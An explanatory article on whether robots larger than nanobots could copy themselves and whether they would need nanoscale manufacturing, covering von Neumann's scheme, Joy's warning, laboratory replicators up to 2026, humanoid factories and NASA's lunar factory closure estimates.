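# Self-replicating robots larger than nanobots: would they depend on nanoscale manufacturing, and what if they escape their limits?

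## What is a self-replicating robot, and what does it mean to say that a large one replicates by nanoengineering?

A self-replicating robot is a robot that can build a working copy of itself, which can then build further copies. Mathematicians and engineers have studied such machines since the 1940s, mostly on paper. Their appeal is industrial, since one machine sent to a desert or an asteroid could multiply there and then produce fresh water, solar collectors or metal in quantities that would be too expensive to ship in. Popular fear centres on the smallest kind, the nanobot, a free-moving robot of microscopic size with parts measured in nanometres (billionths of a metre). But a robot the size of a person, or a whole factory, could in principle replicate too. People disagree about whether machines that large could do so by ordinary manufacturing or would have to build at the nanometre scale.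 The answer affects how fast they could multiply, what they would consume and where people could stop them.

### What counts as a replicator

A replicator is a machine, or a group of machines acting together, that can make a working copy of itself. Writers differ over how much of the work it must do alone. In *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, a history of the idea, Taylor and Dorin (2020) required the machine to collect and process its own raw materials before making the copy. Gregory Chirikjian and Jackrit Suthakorn, who ran experiments on self-replicating robots at Johns Hopkins University, required only that a robot assemble an exact copy of itself from passive components, no matter who made them. Their definition appears in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by the nanotechnology researchers Freitas and Merkle (2004). A robot that snaps together a few ready-made modules therefore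 meets the Johns Hopkins definition but falls far short of Taylor and Dorin's.

The two cases differ in closure, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a replicator can supply without outside help. A component that it needs but cannot make is called a vitamin part, by analogy with the substances that an animal has to eat because its body does not produce them. Even a replicator with no vitamin parts depends on its surroundings, just as bacteria that thrive in broth do not grow in dry sand. Taylor and Dorin point out that copying always requires both a suitable machine and a suitable environment, and they define a self-reproducing machine only relative to some range of environments.

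Freitas and Merkle also sort manufacturing systems by what they produce. Essentially all of today's factories are "productive nonreplicators", which make goods but never another factory. A virus makes only copies of itself. Engineers are interested in systems that make both goods and copies of themselves, and Freitas and Merkle expect copying to use only a tiny part of such a system's capacity.

### Von Neumann's scheme

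The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of replication in a talk in September 1948, published as *The general and logical theory of automata* (1951). He started from the puzzle that a machine seems to need a full description of its product plus the means of making it, so it ought to be more complicated than the product, as machine tools are. If this were always true, each generation of machines would be simpler than the last and replication would eventually stop, yet animals and plants have reproduced for a very long time. A machine that contains a complete description of itself would also apparently have to contain a description of that description, and so on without end.

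Von Neumann imagined a machine in a reservoir where ready-made elementary parts of about a dozen kinds float in large numbers. The machine has three units. A constructor, A, builds any machine whose description it receives. A copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it. A controller, C, sets the other two to work in turn. Call the whole assembly D, so that D = A + B + C, and write I<sub>D</sub> for a description of D. Replication then runs as follows:

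1. Someone inserts I<sub>D</sub> into the first machine.
2. C starts A, which follows I<sub>D</sub> and builds a second D from the floating parts. The new machine has no description yet.
3. C starts B, which copies I<sub>D</sub>.
4. C puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

There are now two D machines, each holding I<sub>D</sub>, and both can repeat the process. There is no regress because I<sub>D</sub> describes only D and does not have to describe itself. A follows the description as instructions, and B then copies it as a string of marks. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, compares this to a Lego kit whose instruction manual is also made of Lego, so that the kit can copy the manual as well as follow it. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene.

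Von Neumann returned to the scheme in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which were published in 1966. He changed the order of the steps so that B first makes two copies of the description and A uses one up while building. He also stressed that the three units can reproduce only in combination.

He also extended the plan to include another device, F, which can be anything that A is able to build. If the description covers both D and F, each round yields a new replicator and an F, so a replicator can also serve as a factory. A random change in A, B or C usually stops replication, but a change in the description passes to the next generation. If that change is in the part that describes F, the offspring still replicates but makes a different by-product. Mutation is therefore possible in principle for a machine of any size that carries its own description. In a broadcast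 architecture, however, the replicators hold no complete instructions and have to receive them from a central transmitter.

Von Neumann's omissions matter at least as much to the dispute about nanoengineering as what he included. His scheme has no scale. The floating parts could be molecules or steel girders, and in either case they arrive finished. He told his audience that he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", perhaps the more important half, by not explaining how real materials become parts. He also set aside fuel and energy. He guessed that a machine would need millions of parts before its offspring could match it in complexity, though he admitted that he had no good estimate. His proof shows that replication involves no contradiction, but it doesn't address who or what makes the parts, or at what scale.

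### One robot, a group or a factory

A self-replicating system can be a group of machines rather than a single robot. Taylor and Dorin describe a large set of different machines that together build a copy of every machine in the set, although no machine copies itself. This arrangement is more natural at the macroscale, which runs from about a millimetre up to a factory, because a furnace and a robot arm can't do each other's work.

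A robot on an assembly line is therefore not by itself a replicator, even if the line makes robots. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, still counted factories where robots construct other robots as science fiction, but in September 2026 the Chinese firm UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou and advertised it as "robots building robots". Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) puts its capacity at 10,000 humanoids a year, with one coming off the line every ten minutes. These are design targets, as *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, notes. According to Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’*, UBTECH's humanoids unload pallets, feed machines and carry materials, while robot arms, manipulators and rotating worktables handle final assembly. Sözcü adds that human workers still do some of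 the precision work. The motors, gearboxes, bearings, batteries and sensors come from China's wider supply network, and a UBTECH vice president told Global Times that mass-producing complex components would be extremely difficult without it. Because the plant makes robots but not another plant like itself, it is a productive nonreplicator in Freitas and Merkle's terms.

The Californian firm 1X is in a similar position. TechRadar's *Ces robots humanoïdes commencent déjà à se fabriquer entre eux* reports that its Neo robots fetch and sort parts for other Neos in a plant with 200 human employees. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, predicts in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* that a robot able to assemble others of its kind is less than two years away. Such a robot would satisfy Chirikjian and Suthakorn's definition, though it would still get its parts from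 somebody else.

### How fast replicators multiply

If every copy goes on to make copies at the same pace, the population doubles again and again in a fixed period, the doubling time T. Starting from N<sub>0</sub> machines, the number N after a time t is

N = N<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>t/T</sup>

One machine with a doubling time of a month becomes 4,096 machines after a year and nearly 17 million after two. The Liuzhou plant, running at full capacity, would make only 20,000 robots in two years, because its robots do not build new plants. Its ten minutes per robot is a rate of output and should not be used as T in the formula. A factory's doubling time is the time it takes to build and equip another factory like itself, including whatever makes the parts. For a conventional factory, that takes far longer than assembling one robot.

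The formula also assumes that T stays constant, but T will change if something runs short. Suppose that each new machine needs one vitamin part and the supplier delivers a hundred a month. Once the stock is gone, the population can grow by at most a hundred a month, however quickly the machines work. Growth is then linear instead of exponential, and the supplier can stop it by ending deliveries.

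### Joy's warning

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared replication because it allows exponential growth. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) wrote that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots share a "dangerous amplifying factor", which is that they can self-replicate. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, but one bot can become many and quickly get out of control. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information. He thought the new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so knowledge alone would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. He proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research.

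Joy described a mechanism for the danger from nanobots, which he took from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. Drexler had described tough artificial "bacteria" that outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. (Freitas uses the word "ecophagy" for the consumption of an ecosystem by replicators that turn it into copies of themselves.) Joy gave less support for his argument about robots. He expected computers to be about a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000, which seemed to him enough for an intelligent robot. From there, he wrote, "it is only a small step to a robot species", by which he meant an intelligent robot that can make evolved copies of itself.

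Joy's claim that this step is small needs testing. He does not explain where the robot would get its motors, metals or chips. Von Neumann's constructor, copier and controller need parts but no intelligence, which suggests that intelligence is not the obvious thing missing. A sufficiently intelligent robot might run the mines and factories that make the parts, which would largely rescue Joy's argument. But then the replicator is the robots together with the mines and factories, which is hard to reconcile with his assurance that large facilities will not be necessary. Such a robot species could still make a departure, meaning any replication or behaviour outside the limits that its designers or operators intended, but it could replicate only as fast as its slowest factory allowed.

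### Three readings of the nanoengineering claim

One could close the gap in Joy's argument by claiming that large robots would replicate by nanoengineering, which means controlling where atoms, molecules or nanometre-sized parts are placed. If they did, they might not need conventional mines or factories, and Joy would have been right to group them with nanobots. But the claim can mean at least three things, and each has to be judged separately.

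On the **cell-like reading**, a large robot contains nanoscale tools that build its copies, much as an animal's cells build its young. In an elephant, for example, molecular machinery in the cells links small molecules into proteins, the cells divide, and a calf grows. Animals prove that a large body can replicate this way, but not that it must. A single large robot that replicated using furnaces and machine tools instead would refute the claim that nanoscale tools are necessary.

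**The nanofactory reading.** A nanofactory is a proposed fixed machine, perhaps small enough for a desktop, whose many nanoscale tools jointly build large products. The usual proposal is convergent assembly, in which small tools make small parts and larger tools join them into larger ones. On this reading, the nanofactory is the replicator and the large robot is one of its products, the F in von Neumann's extended scheme. Taylor and Dorin consider such a case when they ask what would happen to the economy if a nanoscale manufacturing plant could build more plants as well as more goods. The number of robots could then grow very quickly even though no robot could copy itself, and a robot cut off from the nanofactories could not produce more robots. This reading requires a working nanofactory, which nobody has yet built.

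In the **chip reading**, a large robot is built in a conventional factory but needs some parts with nanoscale features, above all computer chips. 1X, for example, fits each Neo with an Nvidia graphics processor. Read this way, the claim is true of practically every capable robot on sale, but it is much weaker. The nanoscale work takes place in a chip plant, which patterns whole wafers with light and chemicals rather than positioning molecules one by one. For the robots, the chip is a vitamin part, meaning one they cannot make themselves and must get from a supplier. To do without the supplier, a group of robots would have to run its own chip plant or use cruder electronics.

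Whether a large robot must replicate by nanoengineering therefore depends on which of the three readings is meant. If it means that the robot needs chips with nanoscale features, the answer is close to yes, at least for any robot with a modern computer on board. But needing chips is not evidence that a robot needs a nanofactory or must grow its young as an elephant does.

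## Has any machine larger than a nanobot copied itself?

A few robots have copied themselves, most recently in October 2026, but only by joining ready-made parts into a second robot of the same design. In most demonstrations, the parts already contained motors and processors. A 3D printer has also printed about half the parts of its own copy, which people then put together. Nobody has built a machine that turns raw material into a working copy of itself. A headline about a "self-replicating robot" can refer to a robot that a person steered, or to a computer simulation.

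### From wooden blocks to robot cubes

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, and his son Roger, the mathematician, began making wooden replicators in 1957. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes the simplest version as blocks with interlocking edges on a shaking surface. Shaking alone does not join the blocks, but if someone adds a pair already hooked together, it tilts its neighbours so that they hook in the same way. More pairs then form until the loose blocks run out. The shape of the hooks takes the place of a description, and the shaking supplies the energy. Each copy needs only one new joint, so nearly all the labour went into carving the blocks.

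Robots took much longer. In 1998 the programme chair of a conference on evolvable systems offered $1,000 for a self-replicating machine that worked at the venue, but Freitas and Merkle record that nobody entered. They suggest that large replicators are rare because they take so much effort to design. But small devices that assemble themselves from a few simpler parts have proved "remarkably easy to build", and most of the machines that followed are of this kind.

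In one early attempt, an engineer named Moses built a machine from 16 types of snap-fit part. Given enough parts, it could build a copy of itself, but its structure wasn't stiff enough and it needed outside help to finish. At Johns Hopkins in 2003, Suthakorn, Chirikjian and colleagues built a robot from Lego. They gave it the finished subsystems of a replica and of three assembly stations. The assembly took 135 seconds, but only a few joints remained to be made. Jones and colleagues call this the world's first semi-autonomous machine to assemble itself from a limited set of parts.

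The best-known demonstration came two years later from Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell University. Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams (2005), in *Self-reproducing machines*, used plastic cubes, each split diagonally into two halves that swivel against each other. Electromagnets on the faces grip or release neighbouring cubes. A stack of four cubes can therefore bend like an arm, pick up a new cube, put it down and add more on top until a second stack stands beside the first. The process took about two and a half minutes, according to the original figure caption, which the blogger pmokeefe (2005) reproduced in *Robotics*. It ran continuously, and people intervened only to refill the two places where the robot collected its cubes.

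The robot made a real copy of itself without anyone steering it. But each cube, about the size of an adult's fist, already contained a motor, electromagnets and a small processor, according to Science News Explores' *Machine Copy*. The robot also drew its power from contacts in the table, according to Cornell's announcement, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005). The robot only arranged the cubes. Like von Neumann, the Cornell team set aside the problem of making the parts. Lipson, quoted in The Engineer, sees self-replication as a continuum rather than something a machine either does or doesn't do. On that view, the cubes are self-replicating, but only to a small degree.

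They also needed each new cube to be in a known place. In the same year, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked how a machine can replicate properly when its components turn up at random (*Machines making other machines*, 2005).

### A printer that makes half of its parts

In 2004, Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath began the RepRap project, which aimed to build a 3D printer that makes its own parts and leaves the assembly to people. Jones and colleagues argue that machines form objects accurately and without tiring, but are bad at handling tasks that a small child finds easy. They compare the RepRap to clover, which needs bees to reproduce and gives them nectar in return. The RepRap's owner gets useful plastic goods.

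The RepRap printer melts a plastic filament 3 millimetres thick and lays it down in layers. A commercial machine made the plastic parts for the first production model in May 2007. That RepRap then printed a full set of the same parts, and people assembled them into a working copy. Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, counted the copy's parts, excluding fasteners, and found that the first machine had made 48% of them. Leaving out the fasteners raises the percentage, because the frame consists largely of threaded steel rods and screws. He thought 67% was possible soon and 94% later, with new tool heads for resin, flexible polymer and a conductive alloy. RepRap's website later put the figure at 70%.

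In percentages like these, a plastic bracket and an electric motor each count as one part. Sells expected that the printer would be unable to make motors, some of the electronics, cable and the heating element until the far future. A RepRap cannot work without these vitamin parts.

Accounts differ on how many generations the first machines reached. The journalist Alistair Rae reported the group's claim that the first child appeared in May 2008 and produced a "grandchild" shortly after its assembly. Sells says only that the child made one of its own parts. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 4,500 RepRaps existed by the end of 2010, two and a half years after the start of their count. If all of them descended from one machine, the population had doubled about twelve times, or once every two and a half months. This is only a rough figure, because some may have come from commercial sellers.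 Still, a machine with low closure can multiply quickly when people want more of it and are willing to do the rest of the work, though the growth could end if they lost interest.

RepRap is also the only machine in this group that shaped its own parts from stock, so it matters what counts as raw material. Jones and colleagues ask whether an etched circuit board is raw, or a plain copper-clad board, or only copper, glass and resin, and they leave the answer to a reasonable person's judgment. Most people would call plastic filament an industrial product. One of the plastics RepRap uses, polylactic acid, comes from plant starch, and the team thinks a person with a small crop could make it at home. The hard step is drying the lactic acid until less than one part in ten million is water, which they did with heat and dry nitrogen. But a person would have to do this chemistry, and it would not supply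 any motors. Jones and colleagues stated in 2011 that no artificial machine had copied itself from raw materials without assistance, and none of the later demonstrations has done so.

### Frog cells that gather frog cells

*Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021) describes self-replicating xenobots, which are alive and, at less than a millimetre across, fall just short of the macroscale. Stem cells taken from early frog embryos clumped into spheres of about 3,000 cells, which within days grew cilia, tiny beating hairs, and began to swim. The researchers then put twelve spheres into a dish with some 60,000 loose cells. The moving spheres pushed some of these cells into piles, and a pile of at least 50 cells could develop over five days into a new swimming sphere. Dishes without parent spheres produced no offspring, so the parents'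 movement was responsible for the new spheres.

The spheres stopped copying themselves after one generation in four of five trials, and after two in the fifth. The offspring became smaller and fewer with each generation, until they were too small to swim. Kriegman and colleagues then used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to search for a better parent shape in simulation. The algorithm found a C shape with a narrow mouth that collects cells. When the researchers sculpted real cell clusters into this shape, the clusters produced three generations on average and four at most.

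However, the C-shaped parents had round offspring. Unlike von Neumann's machine, a xenobot has no description of its shape to pass on, so the improvement disappeared after one generation.

Xenobot parents pushed cells together, a mechanical job at a scale far above the nanometre, but did not make the cells. The cells came from frogs, and people separated them and moved each generation to a fresh dish with more cells. So although molecular machinery inside the cells grew the cilia, xenobots don't seem to be strong evidence for the cell-like reading of the nanoengineering claim.

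### Robots that walk on what they build

Researchers at MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms have instead worked on robots for construction. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) presents a design for open cubes called voxels, each about 10 centimetres wide and 65 grams in weight, that snap together with magnets and carry electricity and data. A robot made largely of the same kind of parts walks over the structure like an inchworm and adds voxels to it.

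They argue for replication by calculating how long robots would take to build a cube. A cube with 2<sup>N</sup> voxels along each edge contains 2<sup>3N</sup> voxels, and the average trip from the pickup point grows in proportion to the edge. One robot working alone needs a time proportional to 2<sup>3N</sup> × 2<sup>N</sup> = 2<sup>4N</sup>. If it first builds a team of 2<sup>N</sup> robots, the time falls to the order of 2<sup>3N</sup>. A team that doubles in every round reaches that size after N rounds, so a cube 64 voxels on a side needs six rounds to produce its 64 robots. Adding larger robots that carry whole blocks of voxels reduces the time further, to about 2<sup>2N</sup>. The calculation assumes that finished robot parts are waiting at the pickup stations.

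Abdel-Rahman and colleagues built the voxels and a robot, but they only simulated the self-replication mentioned in the study's title. Three members of the team, Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld, later wrote that the magnetic joints between the robot's modules were too weak for it to reproduce (*Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, presented in May 2024).

Their new robot uses solder instead. Small heaters melt the solder between two modules, and each joint takes about six minutes to form and cool. With this change, one robot assembled a second from eight modules (two grippers, two wrists and four elbows). A person placed each module within reach and wired up the power, and a central computer planned the movements. When the first robot could no longer reach the top of the second, the unfinished copy bent down to receive its last modules. The two robots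 then built a small beam together.

The robot is still far from producing a swarm. Smith and colleagues report that it made one copy, but do not report that the copy built another. In a test of walking back and forth on voxels, the robot failed 7.1% of the time, mostly because it could not detect that a step had gone wrong. *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025) describes the MILAbot, a newer robot from the same line of research. It was designed with "eventual self-assembly in mind", so a starter robot should one day be able to assemble others.

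### Growth and budding at Columbia

Lipson has since moved to Columbia University, where his group has returned to the subject twice. In *Robot Metabolism* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in July 2025), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built bar-shaped robots called Truss Links. Each link is 28 centimetres long, weighs 280 grams, can stretch by about half and has magnets at both ends. They set two rules for what they call metabolism. A robot may get physical help only from other robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy and robot parts from outside.

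Six links first joined into a flat shape, which crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two thirds faster downhill. The folding was difficult, and the team adjusted the course over 37 attempts. The first success came on the sixth try after the last adjustment. A robot with a walking stick could also help others to form. It stood above a slot, lowered the stick, hooked a flat group of links and lifted the group while the links below shuffled into place. Three out of ten attempts with the final set-up produced a tetrahedron.

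This falls just short of replication. The helper had seven links and the new robot only six, so the new one still had to find its own walking stick. The individual links also moved under their own power, whereas the Johns Hopkins definition requires passive components. And a person at a keyboard controlled the links in every physical experiment. To see what would happen without the operator, Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each with random commands. The flat shape appeared in 44.3% of them and the tetrahedron in none. They extrapolate from what a practised operator achieved on a purpose-built course, inferring that longer runs would eventually have produced a tetrahedron and that the links could "grow" even if they acted at random.

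The October 2026 demonstration is a clearer case of copying. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built robots from a single type of module, which has two triangular segments, two motors, a battery, a microcontroller and magnets at each end. Three modules make a robot that they call a trilobite, and five make a seal. The parent seal picked up five spare modules one after another. The spares folded from a flat sheet into a second seal, and the two seals then pulled apart. The parent kept all its original modules, which is why the team compares the process to budding rather than to a cell dividing in two. The trilobite did the same with three spares.

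An operator watched the parent and sent the command for each forward step and turn. The operator also triggered the separation, which then ran from a stored program. Zhang and colleagues report one success for each body shape and do not say how often the process fails. The offspring could move and turn, but nobody has yet tested whether it can make a third robot.

The cubes of 2005 copied themselves without a driver, but people had to put every new cube in the right spot. The Columbia seal collected scattered modules from the floor while a person drove it. Zhang and colleagues say they are working on a robot that finds scattered parts and builds a copy by itself. Better sensors and control software could plausibly make this possible soon, though the motors, batteries and microcontrollers would still come from outside suppliers.

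### The humanoid factories of 2026

Factories that make humanoid robots work on a much bigger scale, but their robots do a smaller part of the job. UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou started production on 12 September 2026, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). The Cruzr Y1 and the Cruzr S2 carry materials there, according to the company's announcement, which 曹 (2026) relays in *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*. Both models run on wheels, according to Sözcü. UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work they do.

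Each humanoid that the plant makes needs more than 2,000 screws, which human workers drive with help from robot arms, according to Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*. By comparison, the largest robot copy in the laboratory demonstrations had eight modules. At its planned rate of one robot every ten minutes, the plant would need to drive more than three screws a second. Kiến Thức adds that reaching that rate will depend on orders and costs.

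UBTECH also describes the factory as a reproducible model for the whole industry, but people would have to build the copies. 1X has not disclosed how much of the labour its Neos do either. A humanoid that carries boxes of motors to an assembly line does less towards copying itself than a Cornell cube did in 2005. Unlike a stack of magnetic cubes, however, it can work in a place built for people.

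The table compares the laboratory machines and RepRap by what people supplied and how far the copying went.

| Machine | Parts supplied, with size | Steps done unaided | Generations reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose blocks, from 1957 | Carved wooden blocks, small enough for a tray | Hooking together while the surface shakes | New pairs form until the loose blocks run out |
| Johns Hopkins Lego robot, 2003 | Finished subsystems of a small robot | Joining subsystems, with three assembly stations | One |
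| Cubes of Zykov and colleagues, 2005 | Fist-sized cubes with motor, magnets and processor | Picking up and stacking cubes from two fixed points | One |
| RepRap, 2008 | 3 mm plastic filament; motors, electronics and metal parts | Printing 48% of the parts, fasteners excluded; no assembly | One full copy at first; about 4,500 machines by 2010, with people assembling them |
| Xenobots of Kriegman and colleagues, 2021 | Single living frog cells | Pushing cells into piles, which then develop | Up to two for spheres, up to four from C-shaped parents |
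| Voxel robot of Abdel-Rahman and colleagues, 2022 | 10 cm voxels and motor modules | None in hardware; simulated copying | None in hardware |
| Soldered robot of Smith and colleagues, 2024 | Eight motorised modules built on voxels of hand-held size | Stacking and soldering modules that a person fed in, under a central computer's plan | One |
| Truss Links of Wyder and colleagues, 2025 | 28 cm powered links | None; an operator controlled the links | No exact copy; new tetrahedra were one link short |
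| Trilobite and seal of Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Three or five motorised modules | Separation from a stored program; an operator steered the collection | One for each shape |

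## What must a large robot be able to make before it can copy itself unaided?

To copy itself unaided, a robot or group of robots must make every part it contains, every machine that makes those parts and every material those machines use up. It must also supply its own power and instructions. In the summer of 1980, engineers in a NASA study worked out what this would involve for a factory on the Moon. *Feasibility*, a section of their report, sets out a four-phase development programme. In Phase A, a robot arm assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts and passes on its program. The copy must then pass what the team called the Fertility Test by building another copy. Phase B adds other products. In Phase C, the robot receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, so it needs machines to shape parts and must make those machines' parts too. In Phase D, it receives only natural soil and ore.

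The laboratory robots, including the Columbia seal, are still in Phase A. RepRap did some of the work of Phase C, though people did the assembly, which is the robot's job in Phase A.

### Matter, parts, energy and information

Freitas and Merkle divide closure into matter, energy and information. Matter closure means extracting every element and chemical the system needs and turning them into every component it contains. Energy closure means generating enough power in the right form. Information closure means directing the whole process without outside control. For each, the NASA team also asked whether the system could produce every kind of thing it needed, enough of each, and fast enough. A plant that makes only half as many ball bearings as it contains has not achieved closure.

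Nothing known in logic or physics rules out 100% closure. Freitas and Merkle quote an argument by Friedman, another writer on replication, that the factories of the United States can together produce more factories, "or where else did they come from?" The world economy is a safer example, since the United States imports machinery and minerals. Critics object that an economy also contains people, who do much of the work. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system that produces all of its own structure is self-replicating no matter who controls it. This answers the objection as a matter of definition, but a robot copying itself unaided would still have to do the work that people do in an economy.

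The economy is also enormous. Even a site as large as Ford's River Rouge complex outside Detroit, begun in 1918, was not enough. It made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines, using ore, coal, limestone and rubber from Ford's mines and plantations. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly 100% closure, but only for cars. It never built a copy of itself, which would have required it to make its own furnaces, presses and machine tools. The NASA team admitted that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy", and nobody has established it since.

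### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

Closing a gap usually means adding a machine, and the new machine has parts of its own. Suppose that a design starts with n kinds of part. If making them requires machines that add r new kinds for each original kind, and making those adds new kinds at the same rate, the total is

n + nr + nr<sup>2</sup> + … = n / (1 − r), provided that r is less than 1

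A list that starts with 1,000 kinds of part grows to 2,000 if r is 0.5 and to 20,000 if r is 0.95. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends and the machine cannot achieve closure. The NASA team used this as its test of whether a design could work.

Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, two engineers whose work the team drew on, argued that the list must end because machines are different arrangements of the same shafts, motors and wires, and one machine tool can make many kinds of part. This is a good reason to expect a finite list, but the list may still be long. Easy parts can share equipment. A casting machine that makes one bracket can make a hundred others, so the hundredth requires almost no new machinery. A ball bearing, however, needs hard steel, a grinder and a gauge that measures very small errors, and few other parts justify that equipment. The parts left over therefore tend to be those that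 need the most new machinery relative to their mass.

Raw materials behave in a similar way. If an element makes up a share O of the machine's mass and a share I of the soil, and the plant recovers a fraction E of what is there, then each kilogram of machine requires

R = O / (E × I) kilograms of soil

The same soil can yield several elements, so the amount of digging depends on whichever element requires the most soil. Suppose a robot is 50% iron, 49% aluminium and 1% copper. With the NASA team's figures for lunar soil and a recovery rate of 93%, each kilogram of robot requires about 4 kilograms of soil for the iron, about 8 for the aluminium and nearly 750 for the copper. Including the copper therefore increases the digging more than ninetyfold.

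The team did this calculation for three lists of materials. A factory that used all 84 elements of American industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of factory, and one that used a shorter industrial list of 28 elements would need 1,631. The team's own design, with 18 elements, needed 45. In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms were enough for more than 90% closure. Freitas and Zachary (1981) concluded from the same figures that it might be cheaper to make 90 to 95% on the Moon and ship the rest from Earth. A factory with 100% closure would have to do without most elements, because a single copy would take between 100 and 1,000 years if the factory had to process enough soil for all 84.

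### NASA's lunar factory

The 18-element factory was to grow from a 100-ton "seed" laid out in a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots would strip the soil around it, and paving robots would melt soil into slabs for the floor. A chemical plant would dissolve the minerals in hydrofluoric acid and separate the metals. Other machines would cast parts in plaster moulds, finish them with lasers and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The team estimated that the seed could make another 100 tons of its own machinery in one working year, or two calendar years in the team's growth table.

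*LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix on materials for the Lunar Manufacturing Facility (LMF), shows how the team arrived at its short list. The engineers listed the elements the factory needed, then the chemicals required to extract them, then whatever those chemicals required, and continued until nothing new appeared. They ended with 18 elements, 12 minerals and 11 further process chemicals.

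Hydrogen was in the shortest supply. Digging 4,000 tons of soil a year would yield about 200 kilograms of it, and the plant's acids, ammonia and water would use 95% of that, leaving 5% to cover every spill. The team acknowledged that a major leak could jeopardize the whole system. Among other remedies, it suggested importing small amounts of hydrogen from Earth.

The evidence for parts closure is weaker. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* assumes an average part of 100 grams, which gives about a million parts for the seed, of perhaps a thousand kinds. A casting robot would have to produce a mould every 30 seconds. Proving closure would require listing every part and showing that the factory could make it, which the paper estimates would take tens of thousands of hours of work. The paper instead checks that the factory's methods could make the common classes of part, such as bolts, shafts, pipes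 and springs. That makes closure plausible for a gearbox, but much less so for a laser or a camera.

Whether the seed could supply its own power depends on which estimate is right. The team estimated that the seed would need between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts and that its solar supply would provide about 1.7 megawatts. That is enough near the bottom of the range, which the team considered more realistic for its acid process, but not at the top.

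*Feasibility* gives no closure percentage for the whole factory, but it reports earlier studies that found 90 to 96% closure attainable in space manufacturing. The missing 4 to 10% might be microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. Those studies, however, dealt with plants that did not replicate. Closure for such a plant, as for River Rouge, is the share of its product that it can make, and its own machinery may be harder to make than the product. 96% is therefore an optimistic assumption for a factory that copies itself.

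### What 96% closure would cost in imports

Suppose anyway that a 100-ton factory reaches 96% closure by mass. Each copy then needs 4 tons of imports. Growth from 1 factory to 1,024 takes 1,023 copies, so the total is 1,023 × 4 = 4,092 tons. In general, a factory of mass M with closure C that grows from one to N needs imports of

(1 − C) × M × (N − 1)

| Closure by mass | Imports per copy | Imports for growth from 1 to 1,024 factories |
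|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tons | 10,230 tons |
| 96% | 4 tons | 4,092 tons |
| 99% | 1 ton | 1,023 tons |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tons | about 102 tons |

For someone who wants factories on the Moon, 96% is excellent, because it cuts the cargo to one twenty-fifth of the mass built. But growth still depends on the supplier. Each doubling of the population needs twice the imports of the one before, and the last of the ten doublings uses 2,048 tons, half of the total.

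How much the need for imports limits the population depends on their weight. If each factory lacked only 10 kilograms of chips, its closure would be 99.99% by mass, and about 10 tons of chips would supply all ten doublings. Somebody could stockpile that much in advance. The next ten doublings would take more than 10,000 tons, so a light vitamin part limits a large population much more reliably than a small one. Designers could also withhold parts on purpose, as Ellery and Eiben propose with scarce metals in *To evolve or not to evolve*.

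### Desert robots and printed motors

In 1995 Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a replicating colony of small, specialised robots, which they called auxons, for deserts on Earth. Bass, in *Robot, Build Thyself*, describes auxons as the size of a suitcase, while Freitas and Merkle give their size as 10 to 30 centimetres. Some auxons would scrape up dirt, and others would carry it to electric ovens, shape the metals and silicon into parts, or fit the parts together. They would all run on a grid of electrified ceramic track among fields of solar panels. No auxon would copy itself, but the colony would double every three to six months.

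Lackner and Wendt kept digging to a minimum by relying on the ten most common elements in desert soil. Their ovens would separate these at up to 2,300 °C, using chemicals made from the same ten elements. Freitas and Merkle accept this as a limited form of materials closure, but they point out that hot hydrogen leaks easily and could explode in air. They also find no description of what the auxons are made of or of the plant that would make their chips. Chips are a particular problem because the ten elements don't include boron or phosphorus, which the NASA team included to give silicon its electrical properties.

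In *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (2020), Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, identifies the motor as the critical component of a lunar replicator and describes his group's work on 3D-printing a motor. Diggers, drills, lathes and printers are all largely structures that motors move and electronics control. In *Building Physical Self-Replicating Machines*, Ellery hypothesizes that if a printer can make motors and vacuum tubes from lunar materials, then 3D printing is a universal way of making machines, including more printers.

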